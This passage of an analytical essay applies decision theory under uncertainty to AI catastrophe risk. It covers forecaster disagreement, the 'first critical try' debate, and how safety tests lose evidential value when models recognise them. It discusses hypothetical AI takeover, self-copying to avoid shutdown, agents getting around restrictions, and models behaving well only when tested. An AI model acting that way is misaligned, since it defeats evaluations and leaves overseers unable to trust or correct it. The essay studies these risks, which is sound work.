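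A main objection to the rule is that people who follow it may undo their own plans. Suppose this man accepts three bets, which he values at $9. After two tosses, whatever the results, he values the remaining bet at −$25 and would pay almost that much to cancel it. But at the start, he valued playing two bets and then paying $25 at −$37.50, so he ends up with a plan he thought worse than not playing. An expected utility maximizer never gets into this position. The economist Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that people who depart from expected utility will either be inconsistent over time or care about something besides consequences.

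Buchak answers that such people can be resolute, making a plan and keeping to it, or sophisticated, foreseeing their later choices and planning around them. Rachael Briggs disputes that sophistication is enough. Resolution does work, but it requires keeping to a policy that no longer looks best, much as an updateless agent does.

Stefánsson traces the disagreement to one step in Samuelson's proof, from "he would refuse the last bet after any result of the first 99" to "he should refuse it beforehand". Anyone who thinks that Allais's preferences can be rational already has reason to reject that step. The drawback of rejecting it, as Johanna Thoma has pointed out, is that the decision about a bet may depend on whether the person considers it alone or together with all the other bets they will face in life. Considering them together makes people less cautious about small bets, but it has little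 effect on their caution about a risk so large that nothing else in their lives could offset it.

Buchak's rule doesn't reduce the need for a probability, even when the risk is catastrophic and irreversible. Suppose a country can release engineered mosquitoes to suppress a disease. The release would bring a benefit of 10, but it can't be undone and might cause an ecological catastrophe with a loss of 1,000. Waiting yields 0. If p is the probability of the catastrophe, the expected utility of a release is 10 − 1,000p, so the break-even probability is 1%. Under Buchak's rule with the risk function r(x) = x², it is about 0.5%. A country that follows this rule is more cautious than one that maximizes expected utility, but if no evidence about p is coming, its prior settles the choice just as completely.

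### A range of probabilities

Some people would refuse to name a single p, and Daniel Ellsberg gave a reason to take them seriously. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn from it is red than if it is black. They would also rather win if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. The first preference suggests that they give black a probability below one third and the second suggests a probability above one third, so they seem to be avoiding the unknown proportion rather than estimating it.

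An agent can represent this kind of ignorance with a range of probabilities, but it then needs a rule for choosing when different probabilities in the range favour different options. Maximin expected utility picks the option whose lowest expected utility across the range is highest. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. The table applies both rules to the mosquitoes, with shortfalls measured in expected utility.

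| Range for p | Lowest value of release | Largest regret from release | Largest regret from waiting | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 5% | −40 | 40 | 9 | Wait | Wait |
| 0.1% to 1.5% | −5 | 5 | 9 | Wait | Release |
| 0.8% to 1.5% | −5 | 5 | 2 | Wait | Wait |
| 0.1% to 0.9% | 1 | 0 | 9 | Release | Release |

Maximin recommends waiting whenever the upper end of the range is above 1%, whatever the lower end is. In a choice like this one, minimax regret recommends releasing the mosquitoes if the midpoint of the range is below 1%. Maximin therefore agrees with ordinary expected utility calculated at the upper end, and minimax regret agrees with it calculated at the midpoint. The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst expected utilities, which amounts to choosing some other point according to the agent's optimism. E-admissibility is more permissive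 and allows any option that is best somewhere in the range. When the range runs from below 1% to above it, E-admissibility allows both options, which reflects the uncertainty but doesn't settle the country's choice.

The choice still depends on the prior, now through the ends of the range. Two advisers may agree about all the evidence and both use maximin, yet disagree about the release because one puts the upper end at 0.9% and the other at 1.5%. Evidence can still help, since updating multiplies the odds at every point in the range by the likelihood ratio. With a starting range of 0.1% to 5%, a maximin agent would need a likelihood ratio of about 5.2 against the catastrophe before releasing the mosquitoes, and a minimax regret agent would need about 2.6. If the strongest evidence available falls short of the ratio a rule requires, the choice is prior-bound under that rule.

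Using a wide range of probabilities to express modesty also favors some choices over others. An agent who allows every probability from 0 to 100% will wait under either rule, and will keep waiting whatever it observes, because Bayes' rule never moves a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If losses have no limit, as in the dismal theorem, one sufficiently fat-tailed prior in the set can make the lowest expected utility infinitely negative.

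### Brittleness and the choice of range

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) showed that a natural compromise, starting with a best guess and including every prior close to it, can fail badly once data arrive.

In one example, an analyst wants to estimate the average of a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1. The analyst's model is a family of distributions that ranges smoothly from those concentrated near 0 to those concentrated near 1, all equally probable at first. After a single measurement of 0.5, the analyst estimates that the average is 0.5.

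We can now change the model slightly. We leave the thousandth of the family most concentrated near 1 as it is, and cut a narrow gap around 0.5 in every other distribution, making values there a billion times less probable. The gap can be as narrow as we like, so the old and new models give almost the same probability to every event. But the measurement fell in the gap, so the few unchanged distributions now give it a far higher probability than the rest do, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1. A similar change that spares the distributions most concentrated near 0 brings the estimate down to nearly 0.

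Owhadi and colleagues proved that this holds generally. However close the alternatives must stay to the original model, sufficiently precise data allow them to produce posterior estimates across the whole range of values possible under the original model. Collecting more data of the same precision doesn't prevent this. The result measures closeness by the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, or by a related measure, and requires only that the original model give very small intervals very small probabilities. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) reached a similar conclusion in a longer paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, for an analyst who specifies beliefs about the average, the average square and any finite number of similar features, but leaves everything else open.

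One objection is that these priors are contrived, since someone has to build the gap around the data after seeing them. Owhadi and colleagues reply that a sensitivity analysis always looks for the worst prior given the data, though they grant that worst cases are not the only measure of robustness. They also list conditions that remove the problem, such as having only finitely many possible outcomes. The objection seems right as a defence of ordinary Bayesian estimates, which nobody computes from such priors, but it doesn't help a maximin agent, which is committed to acting on the worst prior in its set, however contrived.

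The agent could exclude contrived priors by requiring each hypothesis to give the data a probability within a factor α of some reference value, which limits how much that probability can vary between hypotheses. In another of Owhadi and colleagues' examples, the quantity of interest is the chance of exceeding a threshold, and the highest estimate before seeing any data is 50%.

| Factor α | Highest estimate after precise data |
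|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 10 | 99% |

When α is 1, every likelihood ratio is 1, so the estimate is stable and nothing can be learned. A larger α allows both learning and instability. The table follows the same arithmetic as the dam inspector's report, because two hypotheses can differ by a factor of α² and the odds can move by as much. If the limit applies to each observation separately, the total movement allowed grows with the number of observations. With a tolerance of 10% per observation, the estimate can reach 87% after ten observations and more than 99.9% after fifty.

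Anyone who chooses a range for p must also decide how far to trust the likelihoods. Suppose the country's range is 0.1% to 1.5%, and a field trial gives a result that seems equally probable whether or not the mosquitoes are dangerous. If each of those two probabilities could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the likelihood ratio could be anything from a quarter to four. The range for p then widens to 0.025% to 5.7%, and minimax regret switches from release to waiting, even though the trial seemed to favour neither possibility.

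### The precautionary principle

When governments regulate a new danger, many appeal to the precautionary principle, and few state a range of probabilities. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) found the principle in at least fourteen international documents. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 contains a stronger one, which calls for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

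Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Releasing the mosquitoes might cause an ecological disaster, but not releasing them leaves the disease in circulation, and it might evolve into something much worse. If a plausible threat of serious harm is enough to rule out an option, the principle rules out both. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they attend to one danger at a time and often assume that nature is benign.

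Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes the objection to the precautionary principle as a dilemma in which the weak version is trivial and the strong version is incoherent. Some defenders would apply the principle only to threats supported by a minimum of evidence, but Steel points out that the dangers of the precaution may meet that standard too. Steel thinks the solution lies in proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the size of the risk, but finds the usual statements of it too vague to answer the objection.

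Comparing worst cases is one way to make it definite. Suppose waiting could also lead to a catastrophe that costs 1,000, which the release would prevent. With the range of 0.1% to 1.5%, the lowest expected utility of a release is −5. If the chance of catastrophe from waiting is at most 0.3%, the lowest expected utility of waiting is −3, so waiting is the maximin choice. If that chance could be as high as 0.8%, the lowest expected utility of waiting is −8, so release is the maximin choice. A rule that ranks the options always permits at least one of them, so Sunstein's objection defeats only versions that test each option by itself. But the choice now depends on the upper ends of two probability ranges.

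Stephen Gardiner proposes reserving maximin for cases where nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent catastrophe and sacrifices very little, and every alternative might cause one. Steel replies that these cases are easy and that many other rules would lead to the same choice. Such cases offer little guidance on the mosquitoes, where waiting has a serious downside.

### What delay is worth

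So far, waiting has meant giving up the release for good, but an agent can often postpone an irreversible act and decide later. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and, separately, Claude Henry showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues this option when the agent expects to learn something in the meantime. Economists call the missing amount the quasi-option value. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) defines it as the value of postponing when the agent can learn before deciding, minus the value of postponing when it can't.

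Suppose the country settles on a probability of 0.5%, so an immediate release is worth 5. A year's delay would reduce the benefit from 10 to 9.

| What the year brings | Value of delaying | Quasi-option value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | Release now |
| A test that settles whether the release is dangerous | 8.96 | 4.96 | Delay |
| A test with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 either way | 4 | 0 | Release now |
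| A safeguard that cuts the risk to 0.1% | 8 | 0 | Delay |

Even an alarming result from the weaker test would raise the probability only to about 0.75%, and after a year the country would still release the mosquitoes at any probability below 0.9%. Information that can't change the choice adds nothing to the value of delay. The quasi-option value is therefore zero if no evidence is coming, and also if the evidence that is coming leaves the later choice prior-bound. This is true whether the evidence would come from an experiment or from a mentor who already knows the danger.

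The safeguard makes delay worthwhile even though the country learns nothing from it. Traeger counts this benefit separately as the simple option value, which is the value of being able to act later without new information. The exact rule is to act now only if the net value of acting exceeds the sum of the two option values. People who favour delay when a danger is unknown may have either benefit in mind, and an argument for one doesn't support the other. A country that expects no decisive test could still have good reason to wait for a way to recall the mosquitoes.

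Delay can also be dangerous. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives the example of climate change, where waiting for better science avoids irrecoverable spending but allows warming that can't be undone. If a year without the mosquitoes carried a 0.5% chance of an epidemic that causes a loss of 1,000, the value of even the perfect test would fall from 8.96 to 3.96, too little to justify the delay. The quasi-option value may also be small compared with other uncertainties. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which it justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than how the analysts valued the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

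## Judging unprecedented risks from AI

Nobody has built an AI system that outperforms people at all intellectual work, so nobody can count how often doing so ends in disaster. People who estimate the risk have to reason from other cases or from theory, and their estimates range from almost zero to near certainty. The range has narrowed very little so far, despite debate and the arrival of more capable systems.

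### How far apart the estimates are

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects reference classes for the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people in all areas. The estimated chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes are chosen and combined. The table shows five of the classes, with figures for a fifty-year period.

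| Reference class | Range | Weighted average | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out because a more intelligent one arose | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | Biological causes of extinction may not apply to AI |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | Someone has to decide which inventions seemed threatening |
| Products with serious defects | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | A faulty car differs greatly from an AI with the wrong aims |
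| Harm from AI systems so far | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% | The extrapolation to extinction is hard to defend |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% | An asteroid has no aims |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest, and even the estimate in a single row can depend on a prior. For threatening inventions, Freitas-Groff used a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which works as though half an extinction had already happened. After n such inventions without an extinction, the estimate is 0.5/(n + 1). This is about 6% for a list of 7 inventions and about 0.6% for a list of 81, close to the two ends of the range in the table. With the divided factory inspector's Beta(0.01, 0.99) prior, the estimate for the list of 7 would be only about 0.1%.

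Forecasters don't agree much more after debating one another. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts in relevant fields and others superforecasters, who have an excellent record on short-term questions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report their estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median among AI experts was 3%, with the middle half ranging from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures too close to zero to see on the tournament's graph. The organizers paid participants for persuading others but reported that few changed their minds.

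The wording of a question can affect risk estimates more than the forecaster's expertise does. The tournament's researchers also asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median answer was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events.

A follow-up in 2023 gave the two sides a better chance to resolve their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, would change people's views about catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential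 catastrophe moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the arguments weren't what had moved them.

Each side could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Both groups also gave a chance of around 90% that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and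 40% for the concerned group.

Later surveys cover different people and different outcomes, so they make a poor measure of change.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| People working on existential risk, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
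| AI experts, May and June 2026, if progress is slow | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| The same experts, if progress is rapid | The same | 10% |

The first row comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which also gives a mean of 16.2%, so a minority of researchers must have given very high figures. The audience at the event, a self-selected group at Harvard, had a median of about 50% before it began. The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

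Events have settled some of the shorter-term questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, which favours the experts' view of AI progress by a likelihood ratio of 3.7. But across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk.

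Faster progress than expected should still raise a sceptic's estimate. In the 2026 survey, the experts' median was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. But at the end of the 2023 project, the concerned group's estimate was 167 times the sceptics'. If a similar factor of five applied there, most of that gap would remain even if the two groups agreed completely about the speed of progress.

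### Safe years and the likelihood ratio

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in early 2026, tries to explain this lack of movement. It calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework would give about the same figure on the available evidence. The chance that a tracked asteroid hits Earth is canonical, even though the impact has never happened. The essay argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not, because another year without one fits an optimistic model and a pessimistic model about equally well. The likelihood ratio stays near 1, so the prior odds barely change.

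The essay's two models draw on a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom compared building AGI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Yudkowsky answered with a parable in which people welcome an approaching asteroid because they expect it to make them immortal. The essay treats each outlook as a programming language. As in AIXI, hypotheses with shorter programs in that language get higher priors.

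Averaging over many hypotheses need not bring the two outlooks together. Suppose the pessimistic hypotheses imply an 80% chance of catastrophe and the optimistic ones 1%. In the first agent's language the pessimistic programs are ten binary digits shorter, which gives them prior odds of 1,024 to 1, and in the second agent's language the optimistic programs have the same advantage. If all the evidence so far can shift the odds only by a factor of 2, the first agent's average is at least 79.8% and the second's is at most 1.2%. If the advantage were two digits instead of ten, and the evidence favoured the optimistic hypotheses by a factor of 2, the averages would be closer, at about 54% and 10%. The gap therefore depends on how many digits it takes to translate one outlook into the other. Nobody has measured this for two human worldviews, and it isn't clear that anyone could.

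The claim about safe years also needs qualifying, because a pessimist who gives a date risks being wrong. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists some recent personal estimates. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Three such years without extinction would favour a sceptic by a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of alignment science, who gave a figure of more than 10% within a decade. If the figure was just above 10%, a safe decade would give a ratio of only 1.1. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without naming a period, so safe years would not count against his estimate by any definite amount.

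The essay goes too far in saying that even a thousand safe years would not wash out the priors. If the annual risk were 1%, the chance of surviving a thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000. The only pessimistic hypotheses that could remain plausible after such a record are those in which the danger begins at a level of capability nobody has yet reached. Many pessimists hold a view like this, and the essay is right that, on this view, years spent below the threshold are nearly worthless as evidence. Evidence about where the threshold lies would help.

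The essay next considers evidence that the two sides read in opposite directions, as the shuttle engineer and manager did with the eroded O-rings. Suppose a new model finds many unknown software flaws. The pessimist concludes that capabilities are outrunning control. The optimist sees a warning that will prompt governments to regulate before anything worse happens. The essay models the gap between their views as a random walk, in which each observation either widens or narrows it by one step. A gap of ten steps would take an average of 25 observations to close if 30% of them widened it, and 100 if 45% did. If more than half widened it, the gap might never close.

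But if warnings lead to regulation, as the optimist believes, governments should act after the software flaws come to light. The pessimist presumably expects them to do less. People who interpret an event in opposite ways can often compare their predictions about the next one like this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, soon after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as a restriction under the survey's rules because the models were already out, but the optimist and the pessimist should assign different probabilities to events of this kind.

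Defining catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential creates a separate difficulty. No finite stretch of history can establish that a loss is permanent, since recovery might come later, and the essay proves that any computer program for sorting simulated futures into lost and not lost must get some of them wrong. This counts against very broad definitions but has little bearing on whether more than a tenth of all people will die within five years.

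#### Precursors agreed in advance

As a remedy, the essay recommends finding observable events that both sides accept as precursors of catastrophe, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million worth of illicit computing power on its own. Both sides must also agree, before anyone checks whether such an event has happened, on which way its occurrence or absence should move their estimates.

The 2023 collaboration had already tried something similar. One of its best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown on its own. The sceptics would become more worried if a group found this, and the concerned participants would become less worried if none did. On average, though, the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7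 percentage points.

A simple limit helps explain why the figure was so low. A catastrophe that follows the precursor is one of the ways a catastrophe can happen, so:

P(catastrophe | precursor) ≤ P(catastrophe) / P(precursor)

If a sceptic starts with an estimate of 0.12% and thinks the precursor has a 10% chance of happening, seeing it can raise the estimate to 1.2% at most. To reach the concerned group's 20%, the sceptic must have given the precursor at most a 0.6% chance. A precursor can therefore persuade a sceptic only if it would have surprised them, and the two groups had few such surprises to look for because they had similar expectations about much of the near future. Several precursors in succession could raise the estimate further if each is still surprising after the ones before it.

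### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should disregard estimates of existential risk from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or a good forecasting record. They argue that human extinction caused by AI has no suitable past cases, and no theory comparable to the physics that lets astronomers extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and they argue that a government restricting people's freedom owes them a justification that doesn't depend on a guess they could reasonably reject.

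Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good track record could show whose guess to trust. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never forecasts below 1%. They forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under a common logarithmic scoring rule, the accurate forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to reliably outscore the other. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating rare risks is undetectable in practice.

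This depends heavily on giving the two forecasters different events. If they forecast the same ones, luck affects both equally, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough. Overestimation is even easier to detect in a forecaster who says 1% about a long series of one-in-a-million events. By the rule of three, about 300 such forecasts with no occurrences would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's other point is harder to answer, because a good record on rare floods or bank failures might not carry over to AI. The tournament's results give no reason to think it would, since forecasters' accuracy so far was unrelated to their beliefs about extinction.

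Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to report the upper part of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof.

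One reader replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is a judgment about the probabilities they consider unknowable. They advise governments to choose policies that fit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus said that words such as "negligible" are also forecasts, only vaguer ones. On this view, the forecasts are useful mainly for identifying precursors and tracking changes in opinion, and the exact figure matters less.

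The disagreement matters only for some policies. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of extinction by 2100, and we measure its cost as a share of the loss from extinction. The precaution is worth taking if its cost is less than half the probability of extinction. By the tournament's medians, half the probability is 0.19% for superforecasters and 1.5% for AI experts. Both groups should therefore accept a precaution that costs 0.1% of the loss and reject one that costs 2%. They disagree about one that costs 1%, and unless better evidence arrives first, that choice is prior-bound. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice works well for the precaution that costs 0.1%. For the one that costs 1%, a government that declines to use any probability is still acting as if the risk were below 2%.

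Many AI researchers would already accept expensive precautions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

### The first critical try

In a widely read 2022 list of dangers, Yudkowsky argued that humanity has to get alignment right on the "first critical try". This is his main reason for pessimism, and it does not come from a reference class. Alignment means giving an AI system the aims its developers intend. A try is critical when the system is powerful enough that a mistake would kill everyone, which makes it a trap of the kind that Kosoy and Plaut studied. He granted that people could first learn a good deal from weaker systems.

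Several researchers thought the phrase obscured this concession. Paul Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often treated "you have to get it right the first time" as if it meant "you can't learn anything beforehand". Christiano expected researchers to learn a lot from experiments about what works. Sam Marks said the phrase played down trial and error on systems too weak to be dangerous. He added that AI systems might start trying to deceive people before they were good at it, which would give developers a chance to notice and respond.

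In 2026 Yudkowsky restated the argument and denied ever claiming that earlier experience is useless. The new version relies on engineering history. Engineers could fix many problems on the Viking 1 Mars lander after launch by sending software updates from Earth. But in 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so nobody could send another. In 1993 NASA lost the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapour had leaked and built up during eleven months in space. NASA had experience of earlier probes, excellent physics and ground tests, but together these were not quite enough to prevent such failures.

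Yudkowsky argues that AI developers know far less about what happens inside their systems, and that the change in conditions is larger. Every safe experiment involves a system that could not take over, and a system clever enough to be dangerous may be able to tell that it could not. Its good behavior is then a poor test of what it would do if it could take over, just as a ten-dollar loan is a poor test of whether to trust someone with a billion dollars.

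Joe Carlsmith had separated several of these ideas before the restatement. Having only one try does not by itself make failure likely. Someone who drinks from a bottle of water has only one chance to avoid being poisoned by it, but poisoning is unlikely. The Moon landing worked the first time because engineers had learned enough in less dangerous conditions. AI would be different if people could not learn enough in that way. Readers of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay added that both sides in a war get only one try, yet one of them usually wins.

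Carlsmith also asks whether a critical try has to happen at all. He distinguishes four situations in which AI could disempower humanity:

- One system could do it alone.
- Several could do it by coordinating.
- Several could do it without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short period.
- The same could happen over a long period.

He thinks people should try to prevent the first by keeping any single system weak relative to everyone else. The second and third look harder to avoid if AI systems end up guarding against one another. A long period leaves more time to notice and correct one system's misconduct before the next begins. Passing one critical try doesn't remove the risk from later ones. If each new generation of systems carried an independent 1% risk, the chance of getting through a hundred generations would be about 37%.

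The parties agree that people can learn from weaker systems and that some mistakes would be final, but disagree about how much people can learn and how much of it will still hold for stronger systems. Suppose tests have shown beyond doubt that a safety method works on today's models. Let t be the probability that whatever makes it work today will also make it work on a much stronger system. If that doesn't carry over, suppose the method has only a 20% chance of working for some other reason.

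| Probability that today's results carry over (t) | Chance of failure on the stronger system |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.8% |

Testing today's models for longer would not change any of these figures, just as another decade of takings from the first coffee shop would not help the owner predict takings at the second. To learn about t, researchers need to see whether methods that work on one generation of models still work on the next. If a method has survived all five such transitions so far, an observer who began with a flat prior over its failure rate should give it a 1-in-7 chance of failing at the sixth. This estimate assumes that the sixth transition resembles the first five. Yudkowsky argues that the transition to a system that could win would not resemble earlier ones, whereas Christiano and Marks expect the important problems to show up earlier in milder forms.

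Christiano has become more worried about the near future. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This is compatible with his earlier criticism, because a person can think both that experiments are very informative and that developers are leaving too little time for them.

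### Evidence from current systems

In 2026 AI laboratories disclosed that their own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had misbehaved. These incidents are closer than most evidence to what the sceptics asked for in 2023. Theoretical arguments generally had not persuaded them, but they said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities or harmful power-seeking would change their minds.

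Such incidents are strong evidence that agents exceed their instructions outside contrived experiments, but much weaker evidence about why. An agent might get around a restriction to finish its task because training has made it too persistent, or because it has aims of its own that the restriction obstructs. If both explanations make the incident about equally probable, the likelihood ratio between them is near 1. An agent that took risks for something unrelated to its task would be better evidence of independent aims.

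A count of incidents doesn't give their rate either. Twenty in a million runs would suggest a very different risk from twenty in a billion, and a laboratory that searches its logs carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't. The incidents also barely change t. Developers found and survived these failures, as both Marks and Yudkowsky would expect, Marks on the way to a solution and Yudkowsky on the way to a disaster. Seeing whether a fix for misconduct in one generation of models still works in the next would be more informative.

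#### Safety tests and suspicion

Developers also test models in staged situations before release, for example by giving a model a chance to misuse access it shouldn't have. A low rate of misconduct is evidence that the model rarely behaves badly in such situations. It is weaker evidence about real situations if the model can recognize a test, because the model could behave well only when tested. Several recent models have reasoned during tests about whether the situation was real.

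Suppose a dangerous model would misbehave in 5% of the high-stakes situations that it doesn't recognize as tests, and a safe model would never misbehave. The model being tested behaves well in all 100 independent tests.

| Share of tests the dangerous model would recognize | Likelihood ratio in favour of the safe model |
|---|---|
| None | 169 |
| 50% | 12.6 |
| 90% | 1.65 |
| 99% | 1.05 |

If the model never recognized that it was being tested, a hundred clean tests would overturn prior odds of 100 to 1 in favour of danger. If it recognized 90% of the tests, those hundred would hardly change anyone's mind, and it would take about a thousand to provide the same evidence. Comparing one model with the next can mislead for the same reason. If the new model misbehaves less in tests but suspects more often that it is being tested, it may be safer or may just recognize more of the tests.

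A high rate of suspicion doesn't make the tests worthless, though. The calculation assumes that the dangerous model never mistakes a real situation for a test. If it were equally suspicious in ordinary use, it would hold back just as often there, and its conduct in tests would be a fair sample of its conduct elsewhere. Researchers therefore need to know how much more often a model suspects a test when it is in one, and whether suspicion changes its behavior, since a safe model could be suspicious and behave no differently. Even good answers to both questions would describe the model as it is now, and no safe test can fully reproduce the situation of a system with a real chance of taking over.

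#### Forecasting rare behaviour

A model may also do something harmful so rarely that a few thousand tests never reveal it, although millions of users will. The rule of three limits ordinary testing here, as it did with the factory and the driverless cars. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published a better method, and reported that it gave useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

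The method uses the probability that a language model assigns to each possible output. Researchers can therefore calculate how likely a query is to produce a particular harmful output without waiting for that output to appear. They do this for each query in a small sample and look at the highest probabilities. As in the extreme value theory used for floods, these can indicate how much higher the highest probability in a larger sample will be.

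Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has a 1-in-22,000 chance of producing the harmful output. The natural logarithm of that probability is about −10. If the high probabilities follow the expected pattern, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the magnitude of the worst query's logarithm by a constant factor, which researchers estimate from the sample.

| Factor for each tenfold increase | Highest probability expected among a million queries |
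|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 5% |
| 1.7 | 13% |

If the researchers had run each of the 1,000 queries once, they would almost certainly have seen nothing. The forecast can distinguish a model whose worst responses stay rare from one whose worst responses become a practical problem at scale. The forecast is sensitive to the estimated factor, as the town's flood risk was to ξ, but researchers can draw another 10,000 queries in an afternoon, while collecting more flood data would take centuries.

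The extrapolation assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries. People trying to provoke harmful behaviour will send unusual ones, and an agent on a long task can reach situations that no short query describes. The researchers must also specify the harmful output beforehand, so the method cannot forecast behaviour that nobody has thought of. A forecast for one model applies to further use of that model, not to its successor.

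Forecasts like this could still serve as the precursors called for in the LessWrong essay. Before releasing a model, a developer could publish a forecast and say what a higher or lower rate would imply, then compare the forecast with the rate observed in use. Optimists and pessimists would both have to say beforehand how accurate they expect the forecasts to remain as models become more capable. If the forecasts began to fail at each new generation, that would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view of t, and it could appear while the failures were still small.
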